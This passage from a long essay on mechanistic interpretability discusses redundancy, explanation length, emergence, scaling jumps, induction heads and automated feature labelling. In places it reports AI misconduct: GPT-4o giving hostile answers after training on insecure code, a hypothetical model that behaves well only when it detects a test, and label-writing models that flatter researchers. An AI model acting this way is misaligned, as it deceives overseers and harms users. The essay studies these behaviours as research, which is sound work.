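Someone who removes one component at a time will conclude that neither P nor Q matters, while someone who measures only what each contributes in the intact model will conclude that P does everything and Q nothing. Both sets of measurements are correct, but P is responsible for the answer only in the sense that it normally supplies it. Deleting P will not stop the model from giving that answer, and a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability would need to know this.

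AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a related observation to argue against studying components. Models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, and the article infers that we learn much less from individual components than from how they are organised. This inference goes too far, because we describe the organisation of P and Q by saying what each component does and that P suppresses Q.

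Explanations that assign each part a share of the result therefore fail when parts compensate for each other, but compositional explanations still work. The definition by Gauderis and colleagues concerns the function a part computes, including its response to inputs it rarely receives. If researchers know that Q computes "add 3 unless P is active", they can derive every row of the table. This function is hard to discover because Q does nothing in the intact model. Running the model on ordinary text doesn't reveal Q's role, so researchers have to remove the right combination of components to see it. Even the 26 heads in the circuit for names form 325 pairs and about 67 million combinations of any size. Researchers can't test every combination in a large model, so they need a hypothesis about which components might be backups, such as those that read the same information.

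### How short can an explanation be?

An explanation that satisfied all these demands might be too long for anyone to understand, and AI Frontiers argues that this is likely. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If that much compression were possible, according to the article, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary could describe the main patterns, but it would omit the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones.

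The limit of a paragraph is too strict. Nobody can keep the whole design of an airliner in mind, but engineers understand airliners because they can look up any part and work out how it affects the others. A compositional explanation is meant to let people do the same with a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require only that the length of an explanation grow more slowly than the number of parameters, N. If the length grew as the square root of N, an explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take a million bits, about as much as a short book. But their condition also allows a length of N^0.9, which would be about 8 gigabytes, or thousands of books, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that people could use the explanation.

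The size of a network is also a poor guide to the length of its explanation. Olah's team described the curve circuit's 50,000 parameters in a few sentences, well enough for one of them to build a similar circuit by hand. Work on lottery tickets suggests that a network may need many more connections to find a solution than to carry it out. Some of what a model stores doesn't need a shorter description. A telephone directory is almost impossible to compress, but anyone can understand how it works without memorising the numbers. If part of a model is a store of facts, it may be enough to explain how the model stores and retrieves them.

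The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Gauderis and colleagues express the problem with a formula from information theory, in which L stands for length in bits:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The last term is the length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour from the explanation. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer in each of a million possible cases, and a rule that takes 1,000 bits to state is right in all but 1,000 of them. Identifying one case among a million takes about 20 bits, so the list of exceptions takes about 20,000 bits. Together, the rule and the exceptions take about 21,000 bits, compared with a million for a table of all the answers, but about 95% of this description consists of exceptions. The rule alone is easy to grasp, but a person who relies on it will be wrong in 1,000 cases without knowing which ones.

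Breaking a model into better parts can shorten its description. In an example by Gauderis and colleagues, a small classifier takes 64 numbers as input and outputs an animal and a colour. Describing it as a single block requires 2,096 bits. Dividing it so that both outputs depend on a shared part reduces this to 1,824 bits. Removing the unnecessary link between that part and the colour reduces it to 1,744. The overall reduction is modest, but the two outputs now have separate explanations.

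Gauderis and colleagues offer two reasons for expecting such divisions to exist in real models. The first is a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into pieces that each depend on only a few variables. The number of pieces grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, but it could still be in the billions. The theorem also doesn't imply that the pieces would mean anything to people. The second reason addresses this gap. It is a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. Gauderis and colleagues say that their formal results don't depend on the conjecture being true.

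#### Explanations as proofs

Jason Gross and colleagues tested the connection between understanding a model and the length of proofs about it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and tried to prove that a model's accuracy was at least a given value. Such a proof has to cover every possible input, including rare ones.

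The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that means about 16.8 million runs. Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. If an attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, much of the proof only requires comparing two numbers at a time, and there are only 4,096 ordered pairs. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding led to stronger guarantees.

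Noise, meaning small unexplained contributions in the network, limited the guarantees. Suppose the mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms can each add or subtract up to 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by about 1 point or less, and the model is right. But a proof that uses no information about these terms has to allow for the worst case, in which they all reduce the lead, by 10 points in total, so it can't guarantee anything, even though the model may never make a mistake. The proof could examine each term for each input, but then it would no longer be short.

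This is the strongest evidence for the worry behind the compressibility argument, and it comes from tiny models whose main mechanism people understood. It also shows that the worry depends on what the explanation is for. The noise hardly matters for explaining how the model finds the largest number, but it matters a great deal for guaranteeing that the model will always find it.

### Patchwork or common organisation?

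How hard it is to combine explanations also depends on how a model is organised. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn argues that deep networks often understand what they are trained on, in the sense that they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. But he thinks this understanding is usually *fractured*, because a network's competence tends to consist of many fragments, each reliable in its own area, rather than a few general principles. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz similarly emphasise that language models use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds two numbers.

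Freeborn explains that every network built from neurons of the form max(0, z) divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. Such a network is literally a patchwork, but we can infer little from this about whether its knowledge is fractured. For example, a single short explanation covers all three formulas in the nine-parameter network for "exclusive or". If s is the sum of the two inputs, the output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1.

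If a large model is a collection of fragments, researchers can explain each one mostly on its own, and an error in one explanation will have little effect on the others. But they will need a great many explanations, and will also have to explain what determines which fragment is active. For example, understanding how the model adds numbers written as digits might not help them predict how it adds numbers written as words.

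Alternatively, a model's circuits may share a common organisation. In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a *global workspace*, through which specialised processes share selected information with all the others. Transformers have a channel that could serve this purpose, since every layer reads from and adds to the same lists of activations. If different circuits use the same representations in this channel, researchers need to explain those representations only once. But anything in a shared channel can affect many later components, which makes it harder to explain one circuit without the rest.

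Researchers can test for shared representations by patching. They could copy a model's representation of Japan from one text into questions about the capital, the currency and the language of Brazil. If the answers change to Tokyo, yen and Japanese, the circuits that answer the three questions use the same representation. If only the capital changes, at least one of the other circuits gets its information elsewhere. A model might well pass this test for countries and fail it for arithmetic, and researchers would then have to check separately for each subject how far their explanations carry over.

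## Emergent behaviour and the limits of reduction

According to the pessimistic argument, explanations of the parts might never explain a whole model, because the parts do not compose and because the behaviour of the whole is emergent. The second reason is hard to assess because people use "emergent" in very different senses. In one sense, no account of the parts could explain the behaviour, but in others, researchers may already have one that does.

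### Four meanings of "emergent"

In the 1920s the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that chemical compounds had strongly emergent properties, which don't follow from the parts even in principle, but physicists soon explained chemical bonds with quantum mechanics. Some philosophers still believe that consciousness is strongly emergent. A neural network's outputs are not strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights and the input can calculate them.

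The philosopher Mark Bedau defined weak emergence in 1997 as behaviour that people can derive from the parts only by simulating the system. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle down. The rules determine this number, but nobody knows how to find it without working through the steps.

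In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and work out the rest. Describing large collections of particles requires concepts that the laws for single particles don't contain. For example, the laws are the same everywhere in space, but the atoms of a crystal settle in particular places, and physicists need the concept of a lattice to describe how the crystal bends or carries sound.

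In machine learning, "emergent" usually has a fourth meaning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of its examples is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example first, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

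| Sense | A behaviour is emergent if | Can an account of the parts explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence | It doesn't follow from the parts even in principle | No |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | Only a simulation can derive it from the parts | Yes, but without a short cut |
| New laws (Anderson) | Describing it requires concepts that the laws of the parts lack | Yes, once someone has found the concepts |
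| Emergent abilities (Wei and colleagues) | Small models lack it and large ones have it | The definition leaves this open |

Both sides in the dispute about language models appeal to Anderson, though neither mentions the new concepts when summarising him. Wei and colleagues cite him as saying that changes in quantity can lead to changes in quality. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), their critics Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo take him to mean that even precise knowledge of the details may not be enough to predict the new properties.

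### A stricter test

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to restore the part about concepts. For them, a property is emergent only if there is a shorter description of the system, in terms of a few aggregate variables, that still predicts what the system will do. These variables must "screen off" the details, which means that someone who knows the variables gains nothing more for the prediction by learning the details as well. Engineers can predict how water flows from its density and pressure without following any molecule. The change doesn't have to be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence and expect a genuine case to have at least some of them:

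- *Scaling*: adding components produces a new organisation with a simple description.
- *Criticality*: such an organisation appears abruptly, as when water freezes.
- *Compression*: the system itself makes use of compressed representations.
- *Novel bases*: the system develops a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- *Generalisation*: what the system acquires on one task also works on different ones.

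Krakauer and colleagues also think that trained systems need closer scrutiny than physical ones. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed its atoms to do that. Training, by contrast, adjusts each weight of a language model individually to improve the model's output, so it may have put in an impressive ability piece by piece. A program also improves suddenly when its author adds the last missing line, but Krakauer and colleagues wouldn't call that emergence.

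Good performance is therefore not enough, and researchers have to look inside the model. One candidate for emergence is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activations represent the state of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unproven because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses it. The second objection seems harsh, since the network's predicted moves changed to match when the original researchers altered the represented board.

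On this definition, emergence makes a model easier to understand, because a few variables are enough to predict its behaviour and people can ignore the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for such variables in language models is incomplete. A pessimist who used their definition would have to argue that large models are hard to understand because their behaviour is not emergent.

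### How steady improvement can look like a jump

According to Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of a set of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that jumps like this usually come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer consists of L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. Then

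accuracy on whole answers = pᴸ

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Expected wrong tokens | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then climbs. A small test can also hide an ability. A model with an accuracy of 0.001 will most likely score zero on 100 questions and appear to lack the ability completely. Counting correct digits instead of whole answers also makes the addition results less dramatic. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right.

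Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with size. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced artificial "emergent abilities" in image networks, for example by counting a success only when a network classified every picture in a set correctly.

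They also report that two scoring methods account for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that people had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. One method requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the right option is the model's first choice. The figure is less informative than it looks because it isn't adjusted for how many of the tests use these methods.

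The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and this can greatly affect whole-answer accuracy. A model might either apply the right method and get all ten tokens right, or apply a wrong one and get none. If it picks the right method 80% of the time, its accuracy is 0.80 on both tokens and whole answers, whereas independence would imply 0.11 on whole answers. Such a model could improve suddenly under either score. People also often need the whole answer. One wrong digit in the account number makes a bank transfer useless, so when a model becomes reliable at copying account numbers, the improvement its users notice is real.

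Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They added that this didn't let them predict the model size at which scores would rise. Although the loss per token improves smoothly, forecasting task scores still requires knowing how success on tokens translates into success on the task.

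In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. His experiments don't test that claim, because they concern how fast an ability grows rather than how it depends on the parts. Heating a gas raises its temperature smoothly, yet no single molecule has a temperature. Conversely, in grokking, accuracy jumps while the circuit behind it forms gradually.

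### Jumps that remain

Better scoring removes some jumps in ability but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, using accuracy, the probability of the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is 0 for a perfect model and 0.75 for one that gives each of four options 25%. All three measures started to improve only after the model's pretraining loss had dropped below a certain value. Developers could use this threshold to predict when other models will improve, but finding it requires first training a model past it.

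Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that many jumps depend on chance. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training many is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned a general method and one for models that hadn't.

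Suppose, for illustration, that successful models get 90% of the sums right and the others get none. If the chance of success is 30%, 45% and 60% at three successive sizes, average accuracy rises gradually from 27% to 41% to 54%, but the most common result jumps from 0% to 90% between the second size and the third. A researcher who trains only one model of each size will often see a jump like this.

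The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. So the difference between models that had learned the method and those that hadn't was real, but the apparent critical size was partly an illusion. There was a minimum size, three layers in one series of models, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

They found something similar in language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training with 80 different random starts. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, the models with half a billion parameters split into one cluster that had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and another that had not. The models with 1.5 billion parameters nearly always relearned it. Retraining parts of a finished model is only a rough stand-in for training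 many large models from scratch.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as models grew. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises the research as showing that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it.

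*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) is the most interesting of these studies for the question of reduction. It found sharp improvements even in the probability of the correct token and traced some of them to attention heads. Patching a handful of heads was enough to make a model show an ability before it would have acquired it in training. If this result holds, these abilities are emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues but still depend on a few identifiable parts.

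### Weather, organisms and models

The AI Frontiers article against mechanistic interpretability, by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, uses a broader idea of emergence. Apart from its point about compressibility, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Complex systems have emergent properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack.
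3. Scientists study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't follow molecules, and few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up the contributions of neurons.
4. So researchers should study large models from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons.

The first premise is correct. The second is true of some abilities, but it doesn't establish whether the parts explain them. The third is only half true, because meteorologists and biologists routinely use mechanisms. A weather program divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how differences in pressure push air from one box to the next, and how moisture condenses when the air rises and cools. It leaves out the molecules but still models parts and their interactions. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one amino acid makes haemoglobin molecules stick together, which deforms red blood cells,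 and the deformed cells block small blood vessels. Doctors who studied only whole patients could have described the disease in detail without finding its cause.

The analogy is therefore an argument against explaining a model weight by weight, which hardly anyone proposes. Features and circuits are already well above the level of individual weights, as cells and organs are above the level of molecules.

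Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering* instead. In a simple version, researchers run a model on texts in which someone is honest and on similar texts in which someone lies, then average the activations for each group. If the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the difference is (1, −2). Adding some of this difference to the model's activations should make its answers more honest, and subtracting it should make them less honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

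Such directions are similar to the features of a sparse autoencoder, except that researchers choose the concept beforehand instead of searching for whatever the network represents. Researchers can use a direction to control a behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. This is useful, but it doesn't show them when the direction will fail.

Their list of disappointing results is better evidence than the analogy. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on another collection of sentences. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Results like these are a good reason to doubt particular methods, but they don't support the stronger claim that a complex system cannot be explained in terms of its parts.

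### Does one have to run the model to know what it will do?

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter Park bases a similar conclusion on *computational irreducibility*. A system is irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without going through the years in between, but ecologists can't do this for a forest. Park argues that advanced AI systems will be irreducible too, because like forests they have many interacting components and can bring about new situations that change what happens next. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there rather than study its circuits. He allows that coarse models can reliably predict a few aspects of the system, but only a few.

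That concession matters because a system can be irreducible as a whole and still contain many things that are predictable. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict the fate of every pattern in the Game of Life, yet some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, we know without simulating it that a glider will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally after 4,000 steps.

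People who replied to Park made the same point about AI. One of them, Erik, gave the example of the chess program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. He also imagined researchers finding a computation inside a model that checks whether it is in a test environment, and seeing the model behave quite differently when they change the result of that check. Running the model in tests wouldn't reveal this, because it would always behave well there. Another person replied that Park's argument proves too much, since people predict each other successfully from goals and habits. Park agreed, and said his main point was that reading someone's intentions from the brain is difficult.

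Another reply objected to treating irreducibility as all or nothing, since systems differ in how hard they are to predict. Chemists use simplified models that work well in new conditions, and ecologists have much less success. Whether interpretability researchers will be more like chemists or ecologists is an empirical question, and Park supports his answer only with an analogy.

His argument is also about prediction rather than explanation. The ecologists he quotes say that people can often analyse and explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they couldn't have predicted it. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer has already run it, so irreducibility is no obstacle. It does matter to someone who wants a guarantee about how the model will behave in untested situations.

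### Induction heads and learning from context

Two broad changes in language models are useful tests because researchers have tried to trace each to parts of the model. The first is *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict later words better by using earlier ones in the same text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 34 transformers in 2022. They measured it as the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th. Losses of 2.5 and 2.9 give a score of −0.4, which means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

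In models with at least two layers, the score improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models acquired *induction heads*, the heads that helped GPT-2 small detect a repeated name. If "Zorvath" reappears in a text that contained "Zorvath Quill", an induction head attends to what followed the name last time and makes the model more likely to predict "Quill". It relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, so a standard one-layer model can't use this mechanism. The one-layer models in the study showed no abrupt improvement.

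Two kinds of experiment support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which supplies the missing information directly. One-layer models could then form induction heads, and their in-context learning improved sharply. In small models, removing induction heads after training also greatly reduced in-context learning. We can explain why a larger model has this ability and a smaller one lacks it, because the mechanism takes two steps and one layer provides only one.

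The evidence is weaker for large models. In the larger models they studied, which had up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues observed only that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together. Their score is also a narrow measure of what people usually mean by in-context learning, which is picking up a new task from a few examples. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested this ability in 12 language models and found that it depended mainly on other heads, especially in the larger models. These heads encode what the task is, and many of them had started out as induction heads during training. Induction heads may therefore explain how the ability begins better than how a large model uses it.

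### From insecure code to general misconduct

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the second case in 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*, where "emergent" means that narrow training produced a broad change.

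Comparison models trained on secure code showed no such effect, and those trained on the same insecure code rarely did when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. But the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The exact percentages also depend on the language model that judged the answers and how it scored them.

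Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training. One feature that had become more active responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to restore normal behaviour.

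Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-weight models. They took a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and removed it from models trained on different harmful data, which made those models much less misaligned. They later trained a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without this penalty, the model became misaligned more generally, and this general solution achieved a lower loss for the same size of change in the weights. This resembles Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which training favours the solution that needs smaller weights.

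A broad and unexpected change in a large model therefore depended largely on a few directions in its activations. But the explanation came after the change was discovered, and it leaves open why about four in five answers to the selected questions remained acceptable and which ones would. The label "toxic persona" may be too broad or too narrow, and nobody has described the circuit that leads from the feature to a particular hostile sentence.

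### Behaviour that arises outside the network

Even a complete account of a model would not always explain what a chatbot does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model from the system, which also includes the software around it. Suppose three systems use the same model, which gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. The first system always picks the more likely token, so it says "yes" every time. The second draws a token according to these probabilities, so it says "no" in 40% of cases. The third draws five times and takes the majority, so it says "no" in about 32% of cases.

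Tools and memory make the difference larger. When a chatbot sends a multiplication to a calculator, studying the network can explain why it did so and how it used the result, but explaining why the result is correct requires studying the calculator. A system may also save notes and read them weeks later. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a feature inside the network may then be little more than a pointer to something stored elsewhere. To explain why the system remembers a user's allergy, someone has to read the notes as well as the activations.

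Interacting systems can do things that none of them does alone. The biologist Michael Eisen described a case from 2011 in which two booksellers used simple pricing programs, rather than neural networks, to price the same book about flies on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Each round of adjustments multiplied the prices by about 1.27, so a price of $100 would pass $14 million after 50 rounds. The real price passed $23 million before somebody noticed.

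The result follows from the two pricing rules and the fact that each program reads the other's price, so it is not strongly emergent. This explains the result by its parts, where each part is a whole program. Inspecting either seller's program on its own would have given no cause for concern, because slightly undercutting a competitor and charging a fixed margin above one are both ordinary ways to set a price. If language models replaced the pricing rules, researchers would need to know how each model responds to the other's messages, including messages that no person would write. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see room here for a new field that studies whole systems, which could build on evaluations and on the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

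## What it would take to understand a whole model

Even if researchers explained every circuit in a chatbot's model and all the software around it, and published the results, the chatbot could still baffle everyone, because a correct explanation helps only people who can use it.

According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is *intelligible* to them, meaning that its qualities make it easy for them to use. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility also depends on people's skills, so a theory can be intelligible to a physicist but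 not to a first-year student.

*On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) takes a similar standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, under which we understand some equations if we can say something about their solutions without solving them. Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the brain produces behaviour if the only way to predict that behaviour were to run a simulation of the brain down to its ion channels, even if the simulation predicted it very well.

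Understanding also comes in degrees. The philosopher Christoph Kelp describes complete understanding of something as comprehensive and fully connected knowledge of it, and holds that people understand it better the closer they come to that. Alison Hills emphasises abilities, such as putting an explanation in one's own words and working out what would have happened if the reasons had been different. Either view requires asking how well people understand a model, and which parts of it.

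### Three people who know a lot about a model

Three people might know different things about the same chatbot. The first has a machine that correctly predicts every answer the chatbot will give but doesn't explain any of them. For an open-weight model, a second copy run with the same settings and random numbers would do this. This person can't say anything about the chatbot without consulting the machine, so she fails Feynman's test completely. She could start to understand the chatbot by changing one word of a prompt at a time and looking for patterns, but she could do that without the machine.

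The second person has a complete list of the model's parts, with a correct note on each. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. At five seconds per label, reading 30 million labels would take about 21 working years, and reading a billion would take about 700. With a good index, the second person can look up any single part and understand it well, but he understands very little of how the parts work together unless someone has organised the notes so that he can ignore most of them for any given question.

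The third person is an engineer who wrote the training program and chose the data. She can explain why the model speaks fluent English and roughly why its loss is as low as it is, but she may have no idea why it flatters its users. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, they knew exactly what they had added to its training, but the general misconduct that followed still surprised them. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape and finds it hard to explain afterwards.

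### Is the training recipe the best account there is?

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording defended the engineer's kind of knowledge in 2019. They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network stores what it knows about many kinds of object in millions of weights. A short description may therefore be possible only for the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. They conjectured that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists would do well to focus on development and learning.

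This argument has some merit. Much of what an image classifier has learned is what dogs, chairs and lorries look like, and nobody has a short theory of that either. But the 100 lines leave out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises this objection, along with the question of whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The review also suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained network may still exist. Only certain sets of weights do well on real images, and these may share properties that someone could state briefly.

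Gao and Ganguli recommend looking for such properties by studying all the models that could do a task, instead of one. They cite research on the network of genes that controls cell division in yeast. An astronomical number of networks could produce the same cell cycle, but only 3% were more robust than the real one, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness. For modular addition, the equivalent finding would be that both the Clock and the Pizza put numbers on circles. A finding like this is much shorter than a list of weights, and it doesn't appear in the training code.

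*What Does It Mean to Understand?* (Ierusalem and Senin, 2019), a brief and half-joking reply to Lillicrap and Kording, sets a different test. If someone claims that the best possible network for a task has 100 layers, a person who understands neural networks should be able to answer that 101 would be better. Few developers could do this, since they find many of their settings by trial and error. The test concerns design more than the behaviour of a finished model, but it shows that people can write a short program without understanding it.

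Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that the recipe is the shortest complete description of many networks, but that doesn't make it the best way to understand them. For most questions about behaviour, the only known way to get an answer from the code and data is to train the network and see, which Gao and Ganguli would not call understanding. The exceptions are questions that learning mechanics can answer, such as how the best learning rate depends on width.

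### Who has to understand the model?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) writes that the goal should be to fully understand how neural networks work. A reader replied that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Unlimited time to look things up would not solve the problem, the reader argued, because a perfect answer to even one question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong.

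A research community can know more than any of its members. Mathematicians accept a classification of all finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, though the proof takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors and hardly anyone has read it all. They announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but two of them had to write over 1,000 more pages, published in 2004, to close a gap in it. Specialists in different circuits of a model could likewise each be right about their own circuit while nobody notices that another is missing.

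A community of people would probably be too slow to explain a billion features, so researchers increasingly have language models write the explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the classic procedure. One model reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that opens files". Another model uses only the label to predict how active the feature will be in new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

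A label for a feature can score highly and still be wrong. Suppose a feature is fully active in 11 of 100 texts, ten about opening files in Python and one about burning a paper file, and inactive in the rest. The label "opening files in Python" correctly predicts the first ten and misses the other, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 0.95. If the sample doesn't include the text about the burning file, the correlation is 1.

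If one AI model writes all the labels, it can make the same mistake in millions of them. It may also report mainly positive results or write what the researcher seems to want to hear. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds that a model asked to explain a well-known circuit may reproduce the published answer from memory. In the paper's experiments, agents had to assign a role to each component of a circuit and work out what task the circuit performed. They produced useful explanations, but none of the underlying language models was best throughout.

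*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes several checks:

- Human experts review a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.
- Several explainers describe the same feature, and disagreement triggers a review.
- Researchers alter activations to see whether the feature has the effect that its explanation implies.
- Auditors plant features designed to mislead the explainer, and see whether it falls for them.

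The first check is impractical at this scale. A 5% sample of 30 million explanations is 1.5 million, which would take one person over 60 years of full-time work at five minutes each. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If experts find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen explanations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. But that could still leave up to about 300,000 wrong explanations, and someone looking for a dangerous ability needs to know whether the explanation that should reveal it is one of them. The other checks are more useful for this, because researchers can direct them at the features with the most serious consequences.

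Some researchers ask the model to explain itself, since it may have access to information about its workings that outsiders can't easily get. The survey treats such reports as a source of hypotheses. A model can give a fluent explanation for an answer it memorised, and its own reports can't establish that it has no hidden goal.

### Testing the methods on a chip

Researchers can test whether a method leads to understanding by trying it on something they already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in several early home computers. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, and the "behaviours" they wanted to explain were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

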